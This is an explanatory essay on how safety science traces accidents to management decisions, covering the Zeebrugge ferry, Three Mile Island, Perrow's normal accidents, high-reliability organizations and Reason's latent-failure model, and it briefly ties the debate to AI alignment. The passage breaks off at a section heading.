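# How safety science treats management decisions as causes of accidents

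## What an organizational cause is

Safety science is the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them. It draws on engineering, psychology and sociology, and most of its evidence comes from industry and transport, including mines, ferries, aircraft, chemical works and nuclear plants. For much of the twentieth century, investigators looked for the part that broke or the person who made a mistake. Since the late 1970s, many researchers have traced accidents further back, to the organizations that designed, funded and ran the system. They argue that a manager's decision about staffing or a timetable can be a cause of an accident just as a failed bolt can, even if the manager made it years earlier in another country.

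### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the British car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover and capsized minutes later, just outside the harbour. The British government's page *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the death toll as 193; the report of the formal investigation, published that September, confirmed 188 deaths. Mr Justice Sheen, the judge who conducted the investigation, continued it after establishing how the water got in.

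The Herald was a roll-on/roll-off ferry. On this type of ship, drivers drive aboard through doors in the bow or stern and park on a deck that runs almost the length of the ship with no walls across it. The Herald put to sea with its bow doors open. As it picked up speed, the bow wave rose over the sill and water poured onto the car deck. Nothing there stopped the water from running to one side, and its weight rolled the ship over.

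A lapse by the crew left the doors open. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close them, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who had to make sure they were closed, left the car deck for the bridge, believing the assistant bosun was on his way. The captain could not see the doors from where he stood. Company orders required officers to report problems but not to confirm that all was well, so the captain heard nothing and assumed the ship was ready.

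Sheen then turned to the company, Townsend Car Ferries. Its orders gave one officer conflicting duties, because he had to see the doors secured and also be on the bridge about fifteen minutes before sailing. A manager at Zeebrugge had urged staff to pressure first officers so that the ships would leave early. The same lapse had also happened before, in 1983, when the assistant bosun of a sister ship, the Pride of Free Enterprise, fell asleep and the ship left Dover with its doors open. Two years later one of the company's captains asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were open or shut. Managers ashore treated the request as a joke, and one asked whether the captains also needed a light to show if the storekeeper was awake and sober. The company fitted the lights to the Herald's sister ships within days of the disaster. Sheen concluded that the underlying faults lay higher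 up in the company, which he described as infected from top to bottom with "the disease of sloppiness".

The psychologist James Reason saw this as a break with custom, because most inquiries had concentrated on front-line staff. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) interpreted the inquiries into Zeebrugge and the 1987 fire at King's Cross underground station as finding that front-line staff had inherited poor design, conflicting goals, defective organization and bad management decisions. He also described the Herald's crew as overworked and undermanned. This did not clear the crew, and Sheen suspended the certificates of the captain and the chief officer.

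The case illustrates most of the field's basic terms. An accident is an unintended event that harms people, property or the environment. A hazard is anything that can do such harm if nothing holds it back, such as the sea at the mouth of the car deck on a ferry of this type. A defence is any barrier, physical or procedural, meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. The doors and the chief officer's check were defences, and a light on the bridge would have been another. The proximate cause is the event or act closest in time to the harm, here the departure with open doors. An organizational cause is a decision, incentive, structure or habit of an organization without which the accident would have been less likely or less severe. The refusal of the light, the contradictory orders and the hurry were all organizational causes.

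### Necessary and sufficient causes

Saying that a memo about a light capsized a ship sounds much less odd once one separates two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause is enough, in the circumstances, to produce the outcome. A necessary cause, which lawyers call a "but-for" cause, is one without which the outcome would not have happened. Hopkins (2023), an Australian sociologist of industrial disasters, argues in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* that prevention requires knowing only the necessary causes, because people can learn what would have stopped the last accident and make that change even if nobody can predict the next one.

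The Herald would not have flooded if its doors had been shut, and the assistant bosun would have shut them if he had been awake. If a light on the bridge had shown that the doors were open, the captain would very probably have noticed and stopped. Each of these conditions passes the test for a necessary cause, or comes close, but none was sufficient. The open doors alone were not enough, since the Pride had sailed with its doors open in 1983 and come to no harm. The Herald's open doorway sat lower than usual because the ship was nose-down in the water, which Reason attributes to an unusually high tide and unsuitable docking facilities. Reason describes the causes of such disasters as "each one necessary but singly insufficient".

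An organizational cause is not enough to produce an accident by itself. The company ran ferries without door lights for years, over thousands of crossings, without losing a ship. Such a decision removes or weakens a defence, and harm follows only if somebody later makes a mistake and the remaining defences also fail. This can take a long time, which is why organizational causes often occur long before the harm. Reason later called these dormant weaknesses latent conditions.

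Simple arithmetic suggests that organizational causes matter. Suppose a ship has three defences and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million, so disasters should almost never occur. According to Hopkins, they do occur because defences that people were counting on were not really in place. A single management decision can disable several defences at once. At Zeebrugge, the rush to sail drew the chief officer away from the doors, and the reporting rule meant that no one on the bridge learned of it.

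The but-for test counts too many things as causes. An injured worker would have escaped injury by staying at home that day, and Hopkins grants that any accident has infinitely many causes of this sort. He therefore keeps only those that somebody could have controlled. This is a sensible working rule, but it requires investigators to judge who could have done what, and they disagree about such judgements.

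The test can also require more certainty than anyone has. A light would probably have saved the Herald, but it is much harder to say whether a more relaxed timetable would have, since the assistant bosun might have slept through that departure too. This is why the definition above refers to an accident being less likely or less severe, which is weaker than a strict but-for claim. The weaker wording suits timetables and budgets, which can change the likelihood or severity of an accident without determining whether it happens. However, it also makes claims about organizational causes easier to put forward and harder to refute.

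### Blaming the person, and the row of dominoes

The later theorists were arguing against views that had long seemed like common sense. One of these, which Reason calls the person approach, traces an accident to the state of mind of the person who committed the unsafe act, such as forgetfulness, carelessness or inattention. The resulting remedies are discipline, retraining, warning posters and more rules. Under what he calls the system approach, investigators expect people to make mistakes and ask which working conditions made this mistake likely and why no defence caught it.

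Reason (2000), in *Human error*, objects that the person approach isolates unsafe acts from their context. As a result, investigators miss that different people make the same errors. In the case of the two ferries, dismissing the man who slept in 1983 would not have prevented another man from sleeping in 1987, whereas a light would have helped whoever was on duty.

Reason also cited figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which had analysed 180 event reports from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. The institute classed 52% of these as human performance problems, but Reason reckoned that operators initiated only about 8% of the total and that most began in maintenance work or in decisions by managers. The 8% should be treated with caution, because it seems to cover only the causes that the institute put down to failure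 to follow procedures (16% of the 52%), and operators surely had some part in those it classed as miscommunication or lack of knowledge. The share attributed to people also depends heavily on how the causes are classified, since the largest group within "human performance" was badly written procedures.

The other habit is to picture an accident as a chain. The classic image comes from H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, in the 1941 second edition of *Industrial Accident Prevention*, first published in 1931. He compared an injury to the last in a row of five dominoes. The first domino, the worker's social environment and ancestry, knocks over a fault of the person, which knocks over an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, then the accident, then the injury. None of the five is a management decision. Heinrich told safety engineers to concentrate on the factors just before the accident,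 meaning the unsafe act or mechanical hazard and the immediate reasons for it.

The domino image also implies a mistaken idea of cause, that each event is sufficient to produce the next. Hopkins points out that Heinrich himself did not believe this about accidents. On the following pages, Heinrich concedes that a person with faults may never act unsafely, that an unsafe act may not lead to an accident, and that a fall may injure nobody. Hopkins dismisses the model as a passing thought that Heinrich soon dropped. Hopkins may well be right about the book, but the image persisted, and people who have it in mind tend to look for the first or last domino and overlook long-standing background conditions that did not themselves trigger any event.

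### Turner's incubation period

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied those background conditions in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). According to *The Failure of Foresight* (2022), a blog review of the book, Turner examined 84 British accident inquiry reports from a ten-year period. He wanted to know why people had not used the warnings available to them.

Turner described disasters as a sequence of stages, which *Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023) sets out with long extracts from his writing. At the start, an organization has beliefs about its hazards, and precautions to match, that everyone regards as adequate. During what Turner named the incubation period, events that conflict with those beliefs accumulate, and people either do not notice them or misread them. A precipitating event then exposes the gap between the beliefs and the actual hazards, and the disaster begins.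 Rescue and salvage follow, and then a slower stage in which people revise the beliefs and the rules.

Turner gave four groups of reasons why the signs go unread:

- People hold rigid assumptions, attend to a lesser problem that hides a greater one, or wave away complaints from outsiders.
- Information gets lost in a complicated situation, or strangers on the site behave in ways that nobody planned for.
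- Precautions have fallen out of date, so breaches of them pass without remark.
- People are reluctant to fear the worst, and play the danger down even as it grows.

Aberfan was one of the disasters that Turner studied closely. In 1966 a tip of colliery waste there slid down a Welsh hillside onto a school and killed 144 people, most of them children. Local officials had written to the National Coal Board with worries about the tip. An account by the American Geophysical Union (2016) describes a large slide in 1939 from another colliery's tip about five miles away, and notes that the official tribunal's report has almost a hundred pages on earlier slides. This knowledge had not become part of what the Coal Board believed about tips.

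Turner thought that one person could rarely cause a disaster by a single error, because a disaster takes time and the resources of a large organization. When someone near the top of a hierarchy makes a mistake, the people below carry it out, so the discipline that makes the organization effective also spreads the mistake. He therefore doubted that random coincidence alone could account for large disasters, and he held that by the end of a long incubation the nature of the last error is "relatively unimportant". This view is almost the opposite of Heinrich's. Turner also saw that power matters, because powerful groups decide which hazards count. At Townsend, the managers who could have paid for a light did not see the danger that the captains saw.

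In *Disaster Incubation*, Chris Ansell reports the safety theorist Sidney Dekker's complaint that Turner is still too mechanical and too focused on the broken component that set off the accident. This seems unfair, since Turner gave the final error so little weight. A more serious problem is that every report Turner read concerned a disaster. The sociologist Charles Perrow later remarked that accident investigations leave out systems that have the same characteristics but have not failed. If most large organizations have ignored complaints and outdated rules somewhere, finding them before a disaster is no surprise, and we cannot learn from 84 reports on disasters how often the same signs lead to nothing. Turner recognized part of this problem. He warned against judging decision-makers too harshly with hindsight and suggested near misses as a source of comparison. His material supports the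 claim that major disasters usually have a long organizational history, but it does not show how to pick out in advance which histories will end badly.

### Why the question has reached AI

The subject now matters to artificial intelligence because people disagree about what "AI alignment" should cover. In the narrow sense, it means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. Some writers want it to cover the developer's own decisions as well, such as deadlines, testing budgets and release dates, and they can cite Sheen, who traced the ship's open doors to the company. Their opponents can use the same case to argue that closing a ship's doors and running a shipping company well are different problems, and that they don't need the same name just because bad management can lead to the doors being left open.

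## Perrow's normal accidents and the structure of the system

While Turner looked for the origins of disasters in what people believed, Charles Perrow looked at how the parts of a system fit together. In 1979 he wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and he later extended its argument to chemical plants, aircraft, ships and dams. He concluded that some systems will have serious accidents even if everybody who runs them does a good job. He called these "normal accidents" because they follow from the structure of the system, however rarely they happen. In *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984, Perrow (1999) explains this use of "normal" by pointing out that it is normal for people to die, though each person dies only once.

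### Complexity and coupling

Perrow rates systems on two scales. The first is interactive complexity, the capacity of a system's parts to affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see. Many chemical plants, for example, use waste heat from one stage to warm another. This saves fuel, but a fault in the heat exchanger upsets both stages at once, and the operators see the symptoms of both mixed together. Linear interactions, at the other end of the scale, follow the planned sequence of work or are at least easy to see.

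Parts can also interact just because they are close together, even if nobody designed them to affect each other. In one of Perrow's cases, the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis scraped over a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded.

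The second scale is coupling. A tightly coupled system has no slack, so a change in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. The process cannot wait, the steps have to come in a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the result. Designers must build in any spares or substitutes beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can stop, improvise or do things in another order.

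The two scales give a chart with four quarters:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants |
| **Loose coupling** | The post office | Universities |

When a dam breaks, people understand what is happening but cannot hold the water back. In a post office, the work is simple and the letters can wait. A university has many unplanned interactions, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant can confuse its operators and leave them no time to work out what is wrong.

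Perrow expects system accidents, his other name for normal accidents, mainly in that last quarter. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. In the far more common component-failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an expected sequence. Piccard (2011), in a *Book Review* written for a university course, reports Perrow's estimates for American nuclear plants, which filed about 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow thought that a tenth of these described accidents and that 5% to 10% of the accidents were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, nearly all of them minor.

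### Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island had two loops of water. The primary loop ran through the core at high pressure and carried its heat away. It passed the heat to a secondary loop, where the water turned to steam and drove a turbine. On 28 March 1979 four things went wrong, all within thirteen seconds by Piccard's account:

1. The pumps on the secondary loop stopped. The probable reason was that about a cup of water had leaked from a seal in the equipment that purifies the loop's water and set off a false signal. The turbine shut down, and the core lost its normal means of getting rid of heat.
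2. Emergency pumps started up, but they were pumping against closed valves. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days earlier and nobody had reopened them. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this, and it took the operators eight minutes to find out.
3. The reactor shut itself down, but nuclear fuel goes on giving off heat for days after the chain reaction stops. Pressure rose in the primary loop, and a relief valve opened to let some of it out. The valve should then have closed. It stuck open, and cooling water poured out of the loop.
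4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. In fact the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close.

High-pressure pumps then began forcing cold water into the core. This was the right response to a leak, but the operators did not know they had one. No gauge showed how much water was in the core, but one showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam to protect the pipes from shocks. The operators had been trained never to let this tank fill up, because without the cushion a shock could burst a pipe. So they cut back the flow from the pumps, even though the core was running out of water.

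The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and about a third of the coolant escaped. More than half of the core melted. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow credits someone who had just arrived, about two hours into the accident, with the insight that saved the rest of the core. Meanwhile, the overheated metal around the fuel had reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which later exploded with about half the force the containment building could withstand.

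Perrow argues that the operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four failures alone. Together, the failures produced readings that made sense only to somebody who already knew about the stuck valve. His 1981 article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, describes a control room with so many alarms sounding that the operators had to turn some off, and a computer printout that at one point was an hour and a half behind. One supervisor testified that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about".

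The presidential commission blamed almost everybody, but the operators most of all. Perrow replies that cutting back the water was judged an error only afterwards. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, feared a full pressurizer as much as the operators did. After the accident, the company told plants to keep the water flowing. When another plant followed the new instructions a few months later, they proved dangerous, and the company returned to something close to the old ones. I find this the most persuasive detail in Perrow's case because it shows experts struggling to write a good rule even after studying the accident at leisure.

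### Why more safety devices may not help

Perrow argues that adding defences to make it less likely that all of them fail together also adds parts, and each part can break, mislead people or interact with the others. The misleading light at Three Mile Island, for example, was a safety improvement that the plant had installed after the same relief valve failed earlier.

His best-known example is the Fermi reactor near Monroe, Michigan, which was cooled by liquid sodium. An advisory committee on reactor safety had insisted on an extra precaution, and the builders added pieces of zirconium sheet that did not appear on the blueprints. In 1966 the flowing sodium tore one loose. The piece blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted. According to Piccard, Perrow classed this as a component-failure accident. It therefore shows that a safety device can cause an accident, but it does not illustrate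 the baffling interactions that his theory mainly concerns. Poor design and careless construction explain much of the accident.

Backups can also change how people behave. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow on this and give the Challenger space shuttle as an example. The managers who approved its last launch relied partly on a second rubber seal to hold if the first failed, but the first seal's failure led the second to fail too.

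Better management runs into a different difficulty, because a system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs centralized and decentralized control at the same time. Tight coupling requires centralized control because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system, so they need to decide on the responses in advance and have everyone follow them. But in a complex system, only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults, and they must be free to depart from the plan. Perrow doubted that an organization could do both. He found that risky systems usually erred towards centralization, which designers and managers tend to prefer, and he saw no clear solution other than redesigning the system and accepting lower efficiency.

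### Where management enters

Perrow writes that in the purest kind of system accident, nobody did anything seriously wrong, including the designers and managers. On his account, the decision that matters most was the earlier one to build a complex and tightly coupled system and to run it where it could kill a great many people. This decision is still an organizational cause in the sense used here, since the accident could not have happened without it. But company boards, regulators and governments are more responsible for it than the plant manager.

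These choices usually have a commercial reason. The steam generators in Three Mile Island's Babcock & Wilcox reactor could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes for two designs by other firms that Perrow cites. In return, the reactor could keep running when the turbine shut down, which spared the owner an expensive stoppage. After the accident, the company had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did.

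Perrow's advice on a system depends on how much harm it could do and how expensive it would be to do without it. Piccard describes the chart in the 1984 book that sorts technologies on this basis. Perrow would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict some shipping and some DNA research, and tolerate and improve chemical plants, air traffic control and mining. His later advice leaves more room for redesign. In the 2001 article, he says that the most dangerous systems should be abandoned, sharply scaled back or rebuilt with simpler interactions and looser coupling. He points out, for instance, that engineers need not put pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants.

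Perrow links ordinary bad management mostly to component failure accidents rather than system accidents. He blames preventable component failures on pressure to produce, on investigators with an interest in blaming operators, and on companies' ability to pass the cost of accidents on to the public. He argues that pressure to produce also makes system accidents more likely, because it increases the number of small failures that might combine.

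Perrow put Challenger in this preventable class. He writes of the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters that "none of these were truly system accidents", because designers, managers and workers had all made large, avoidable mistakes. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalls that in 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but he counts neither as a normal accident. The owner of the Fukushima plant had admitted to ignoring warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and Perrow concluded that complexity and coupling had aided the disaster without causing it.

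### The high-reliability reply

Some researchers thought Perrow was too gloomy and looked at organizations that do dangerous work but seldom have disasters. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded deck. Their group also studied air traffic control and the running of an electricity grid, but they considered carrier flight operations the most extreme of all the activities it had examined.

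They called such organizations "high-reliability organizations" and identified features they had in common, including deep technical knowledge, stable procedures, a high priority on safety, close attention to small problems and a habit of learning from them. Their answer to Perrow's dilemma about control was that if everyone shares a strong culture of reliability, leaders can set the direction from the centre and still trust people on the deck to act for themselves.

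Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He collected accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons and asked which theory explained them better. According to Perrow, Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and the organizations often failed to learn from accidents or learned the wrong lessons, because their members were protecting their own interests. Perrow welcomed this as an addition to his theory. But Hopkins, the sociologist whose account of necessary causes appeared earlier, argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that bringing in group interests and power replaces the theory instead of extending it. This seems right, since groups can protect their interests in any organization, whether or not its technology is complex.

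None of the near misses in Sagan's evidence ended in an accidental nuclear explosion. Leveson and colleagues observe that one reader can take this as luck and another as proof that the defences worked.

### The engineers' objections

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who developed a rival model called STAMP, thinks that both sides went wrong. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous and that backups have limits, but they deny that accidents are therefore inevitable. In their view, Perrow reaches this conclusion because he considers only one engineering remedy, backups. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a safe one, remove needless complexity, loosen the coupling, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly.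 Designers also do not need to foresee every accident, because some protections, such as lifeboats on a sinking ship, help whatever the cause.

This is a good reply to the claim that safety measures always add complexity, but it is not entirely fair to Perrow, who himself recommended simpler and looser designs. The remaining disagreement is about how much redesign can achieve. Perrow thought that nuclear power, at least in its existing form, could not be made safe enough. The MIT engineers think that each design needs its own assessment, and that society has to decide how much risk to accept in return for efficiency.

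Dulac and colleagues criticize the high-reliability researchers more sharply. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the contact between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. The high-reliability researchers themselves describe the people in these organizations as knowing nearly everything technical about their work, which does not fit what Perrow meant by complexity. On this reading, the safe organizations support his theory.

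The critics add that safety was unusually easy to put first in the organizations studied. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, and a carrier on exercises can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Most organizations have another main purpose, such as selling chemicals or launching spacecraft, and must weigh safety against it. The Space Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers, each allowing a launch despite a problem that engineers had not fully resolved. Advice drawn from carriers would not obviously have helped a manager decide which of these problems to deal with first.

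Rochlin and his co-authors, however, had described carriers as working under tight coupling and severe time pressure. Two groups of experts therefore disagreed about which quarter of the chart the same ships belonged in. This is a problem for everyone in the debate, because the two sides had no agreed way to measure coupling. Perrow recognized the danger in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. He admits there that he may have placed some systems on the chart partly by how often they had accidents, in which case the chart cannot also be used to explain those accidents.

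Leveson and colleagues also object that the chart does not match accident rates. Airliners are in its most dangerous quarter but very rarely crash, while mining is in a safer quarter but has killed a great many people. But Perrow never claimed that his chart predicted the total number of accidents. He says mines mostly have component-failure accidents, and a system can have many of those but hardly any system accidents. This defence makes the theory hard to test. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a clean record never rules out a future normal accident, and that an analyst can often decide whether one has happened by redrawing the boundaries of the system. Perrow did welcome a study of petroleum plants by Wolf and Berniker (1999), which measured complexity and coupling and supported his theory.

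### Does Three Mile Island fit?

Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory covers only a very small class of accidents. Perrow could accept this, since he always said that system accidents were rare, and a rare accident still matters if it can kill thousands. But he excludes most of the famous disasters of the period from this category, so his theory rests heavily on Three Mile Island. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) argues that even this was not a system accident. He thinks that management failures explain it well enough, and that this explanation protects operators from unfair blame just as well as Perrow's does.

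Perrow's own writing partly supports Hopkins. In 2012 he defined a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to be safe. But in 2001 he had written that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard. By the 2012 definition, Three Mile Island, his main example, does not qualify as a normal accident.

In September 1977, the same type of relief valve as at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the operators there also cut back the water. The plant was running at only 9% of its capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer investigated and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with this equipment. According to Perrow, people at the company passed the memo around for months. When a colleague finally asked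 the manager who was supposed to be reviewing it, the manager said something like "no problem" and hurried off to a meeting, leaving the colleague unsure which problem he meant. The company sent out the warning only after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Perrow does not see this as a failure of management. He says the staff had more urgent work and the memo looked important only in hindsight. The industry's regulator was receiving about 2,000 event reports a year, and nobody could have acted on them all. Even with the warning, the operators would have had to realize they were in the kind of accident it described.

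These are reasonable excuses for the individuals, but they do not make the accident unforeseeable. The company's own engineer had seen nearly the same sequence of events and written down what to do about it. A warning might not have saved the reactor, but it would have improved the odds, which is enough to make the delay an organizational cause. This is compatible with Perrow's explanation, since the operators would have benefited both from a more forgiving reactor that gave them time to recover from their confusion and from a better-run company that told them what had happened in Ohio.

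## Reason's model of how management decisions weaken defences

Managers at Babcock & Wilcox had the warning about the relief valve for months, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received it. James Reason, the psychologist who wrote about the Herald's crew, wanted a general account of how a decision in an office affects people in a control room, a cockpit or a ship. He published a first version in 1990 and revised it over the next ten years. The final version, the "Swiss cheese model", is one of the best-known images in safety science, although it leaves out most of what he said about managers.

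### One budget cut, five levels

In his 1990 paper, Reason starts from what any organization needs in order to produce something, whether electricity or ferry crossings. He lists five elements: decision makers, line management, preconditions, productive activities and defences. Trouble that begins with the decision makers can work its way through all the others. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, a report for the American aviation regulator, describe how a budget cut can do this in a flying organization. With a few invented details, their example runs as follows:

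1. Decision makers set the goals and share out money, equipment, people and time. The heads of an air service are short of money and cut its budget.
2. Line managers carry out the decision in their own departments. The training department cancels courses and flying hours. The operations department still has flights to fill, so it pairs two inexperienced pilots for a night flight in bad weather.
3. Preconditions are the state of the people and equipment when the work starts. These pilots are tired and out of practice, and nobody has taught them how to divide the work between them.
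4. Productive activities are the work itself, which can now go wrong through an unsafe act. A warning light burns out. Both pilots try to fix it, and neither notices that the aircraft is descending.
5. Defences should catch the mistake. An alarm ought to warn the crew that they are too low, but the maintenance department lost money in the same cut and put off testing it. The alarm stays silent and the aircraft hits the ground.

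The pilots' inattention is an active failure, an error or violation by front-line staff that has an immediate bad effect. The cut, the pairing and the untested alarm are latent failures, because they existed well before anyone could have recognized the start of an accident. The two types differ more in timing than in the rank of the people responsible, so latent failures are not always managerial. Reason thought latent failures came mostly from people far from the work, but he included maintenance staff among them, along with designers, regulators and managers. By his definition, the workers who left the emergency valves shut at Three Mile Island two days before the accident also created a latent failure.

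In 1990 Reason assumed that latent failures began mainly with errors by senior people. He later changed the term to "latent conditions" because a decision can weaken a system without being an error. He did so on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who worked with him, according to Larouzee and Le Coze's history of the model, *Good and bad reasons* (2020). The heads of the air service, for example, may have had no better option. In his 2000 article, Reason wrote that such decisions "may be mistaken, but they need not be". Calling a decision an organizational cause therefore does not in itself criticize whoever made it.

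### Pathogens, types and tokens

Reason compared latent failures to "resident pathogens", agents of disease that live harmlessly in the body until they combine with something else, such as stress or a toxin. He concluded that the more pathogens a system contains, the more likely some of them are to meet the trigger they need. Complex, tightly coupled systems contain more pathogens, but simple systems have fewer defences, so it takes fewer pathogens to cause an accident in them. He also argued that people near the top of an organization have the most opportunity to introduce pathogens, and that although nobody can foresee every trigger, someone with enough access and knowledge can look for the pathogens beforehand.

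He therefore thought that safety staff spent too much effort on preventing particular errors. To explain why, he used a distinction between types and tokens, which the psychologist Patrick Hudson was the first to apply to accidents. A type is a general kind of thing, and a token is an instance of it. Poor training, for example, is a type of failure whose tokens among the workforce include ignorance of the system, a heavy workload and a poor sense of what is dangerous. Each of these is in turn a type that can produce any number of unsafe acts, many too odd to predict.

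Poor training can produce many different preconditions, and a single precondition, such as time pressure, can come from bad scheduling, poor procedures or a maintenance failure. If the air service responds to the crash by ordering crews never to work on a warning light together, it deals with only one token. The next undertrained crew will make some other mistake, and better training would have helped with both. Reason called the habit of targeting individual unsafe acts "tokenism". In 2000 he compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time but can get rid of only by draining the swamp.

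Reason described the pathogen metaphor as far from a workable theory and compared it to the discredited idea that some people are prone to accidents by nature. That idea failed when researchers found that different people had the most accidents at different times, and that no clear accident-prone personality existed. Reason thought his own idea would fail too if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. For it to succeed, he thought, researchers had to find general indicators for organizations, similar to blood pressure, and show that these were linked to accidents in many kinds of system.

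Reason could cite one encouraging result, from a study by U. Kjellén that compared safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar. Top managers' concern with safety best distinguished the two groups, followed by a good safety information system. Unlike Turner's 84 inquiry reports, the study included organizations that had done well.

### Why production tends to win

Reason thought that production and safety were compatible in the long run but competed for money and time in the short run, and that managers would usually favour production. One reason he gave was that money spent on production has a fairly certain return, while the return on safety spending is less certain because chance plays a large part in accidents. In any one year, a careless company may have fewer accidents than a careful one.

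Managers also constantly receive production figures that are prompt, clear and often encouraging. News about safety is mostly bad, arrives irregularly and may be misleading. The heads of the air service would know at once how much money they had saved, but the extra risk would not appear in any accounts.

Even when managers receive bad news about safety, they may blame careless operators. The many safety devices they have already installed make this explanation more convincing. They then order more discipline without changing the budget, which makes another accident more likely.

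Reason's remedy was better feedback. Most organizations count accidents and injuries, but these counts come too late to prevent the harm. Some also audit unsafe acts, but the results usually reach only junior supervisors. Reason wanted top managers to receive information about preconditions and the running of departments as well, and said that channels for this seldom existed. Information alone would not be enough, since managers may deny a problem or patch it locally instead of reforming the system that produced it. For example, the Townsend managers who laughed at the request for a door light had the information but denied the problem.

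This part of the model is persuasive because it does not assume that anyone is wicked or stupid. But Reason supports it mostly by arguing from incentives and gives little direct evidence of how often managers choose production over safety.

### What the nuclear event reports show

Reason's main numerical evidence was the nuclear industry's list of 387 root causes from 180 event reports. He attributed about 8% of these causes to operators, a figure that is doubtful, as noted earlier. The institute classed 52% of the causes as human performance problems. Another 33% were design faults, 7% were manufacturing faults, 3% were external causes, and 5% were other or unknown. Reason added the first three groups together and concluded that at least 92% of the causes were man-made, but this is not very surprising because almost everything in a nuclear plant is man-made.

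The count supports Reason's claim that most causes did not begin with the operators, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that they began with managers. Within human performance, which accounts for 52% of all causes, the headings that plainly describe management are planning or scheduling (10%), supervision (3%) and policy (2%). Together these make up 15% of the human performance causes, or about 8% of all causes, which is about the same share as operators. Management becomes the larger source only if one traces bad procedures, poor training or faulty designs back to managers' decisions. That is often reasonable, but Reason's theory is the justification for doing it, so the count cannot then be independent evidence for the theory.

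Because the reports list about two causes each, a share of causes is also different from a share of events. If the 31 or so operator causes all came from different events, operators helped to start about one event in six. Like Turner's inquiries, the reports cover only cases where something had gone wrong, so nobody can tell from them how dangerous bad procedures are.

### Four defences and a budget cut

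A list of causes also hides the danger of a single decision that weakens several defences together. The earlier arithmetic about a ship's defences left this out, and some invented numbers show how much it matters. If four independent defences each fail 1 time in 100, the chance that all four fail together is

(1/100)⁴ = 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that a budget cut is in force 1 time in 1,000, and that while it lasts each defence fails half the time. The chance that the cut is in force and all four defences fail is

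1/1,000 × (1/2)⁴ = 1 in 16,000.

The hazard now gets through the defences about 6,000 times as often as before. Although the cut is rarely in force, nearly all of the accidents happen during it.

Testing the defences one by one would not reveal the problem. Averaged over good times and bad, each defence fails about 1.05 times in 100 instead of once, a change that few people would notice. An engineer who multiplied the four averages would put the risk at about 1 in 83 million.

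Extra defences may help less than people expect. A fifth defence weakened by the same cut only halves the risk, to 1 in 32,000. A fifth defence with its own protected budget still fails only 1 time in 100 during the cut, so it reduces the risk to 1 in 1.6 million. It therefore makes sense to ask who pays for a defence as well as how well it works.

The example shows only that shared causes can matter enormously. Organizations seldom know how often such a condition is present or how much it weakens each defence, and it would do much less damage if it weakened them less than the example assumes. The example also doesn't cover cases where one failure causes the next. Hopkins notes that barriers are often not fully independent, and that in some accidents the failure of one caused the others to fail.

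### From planes to slices of cheese

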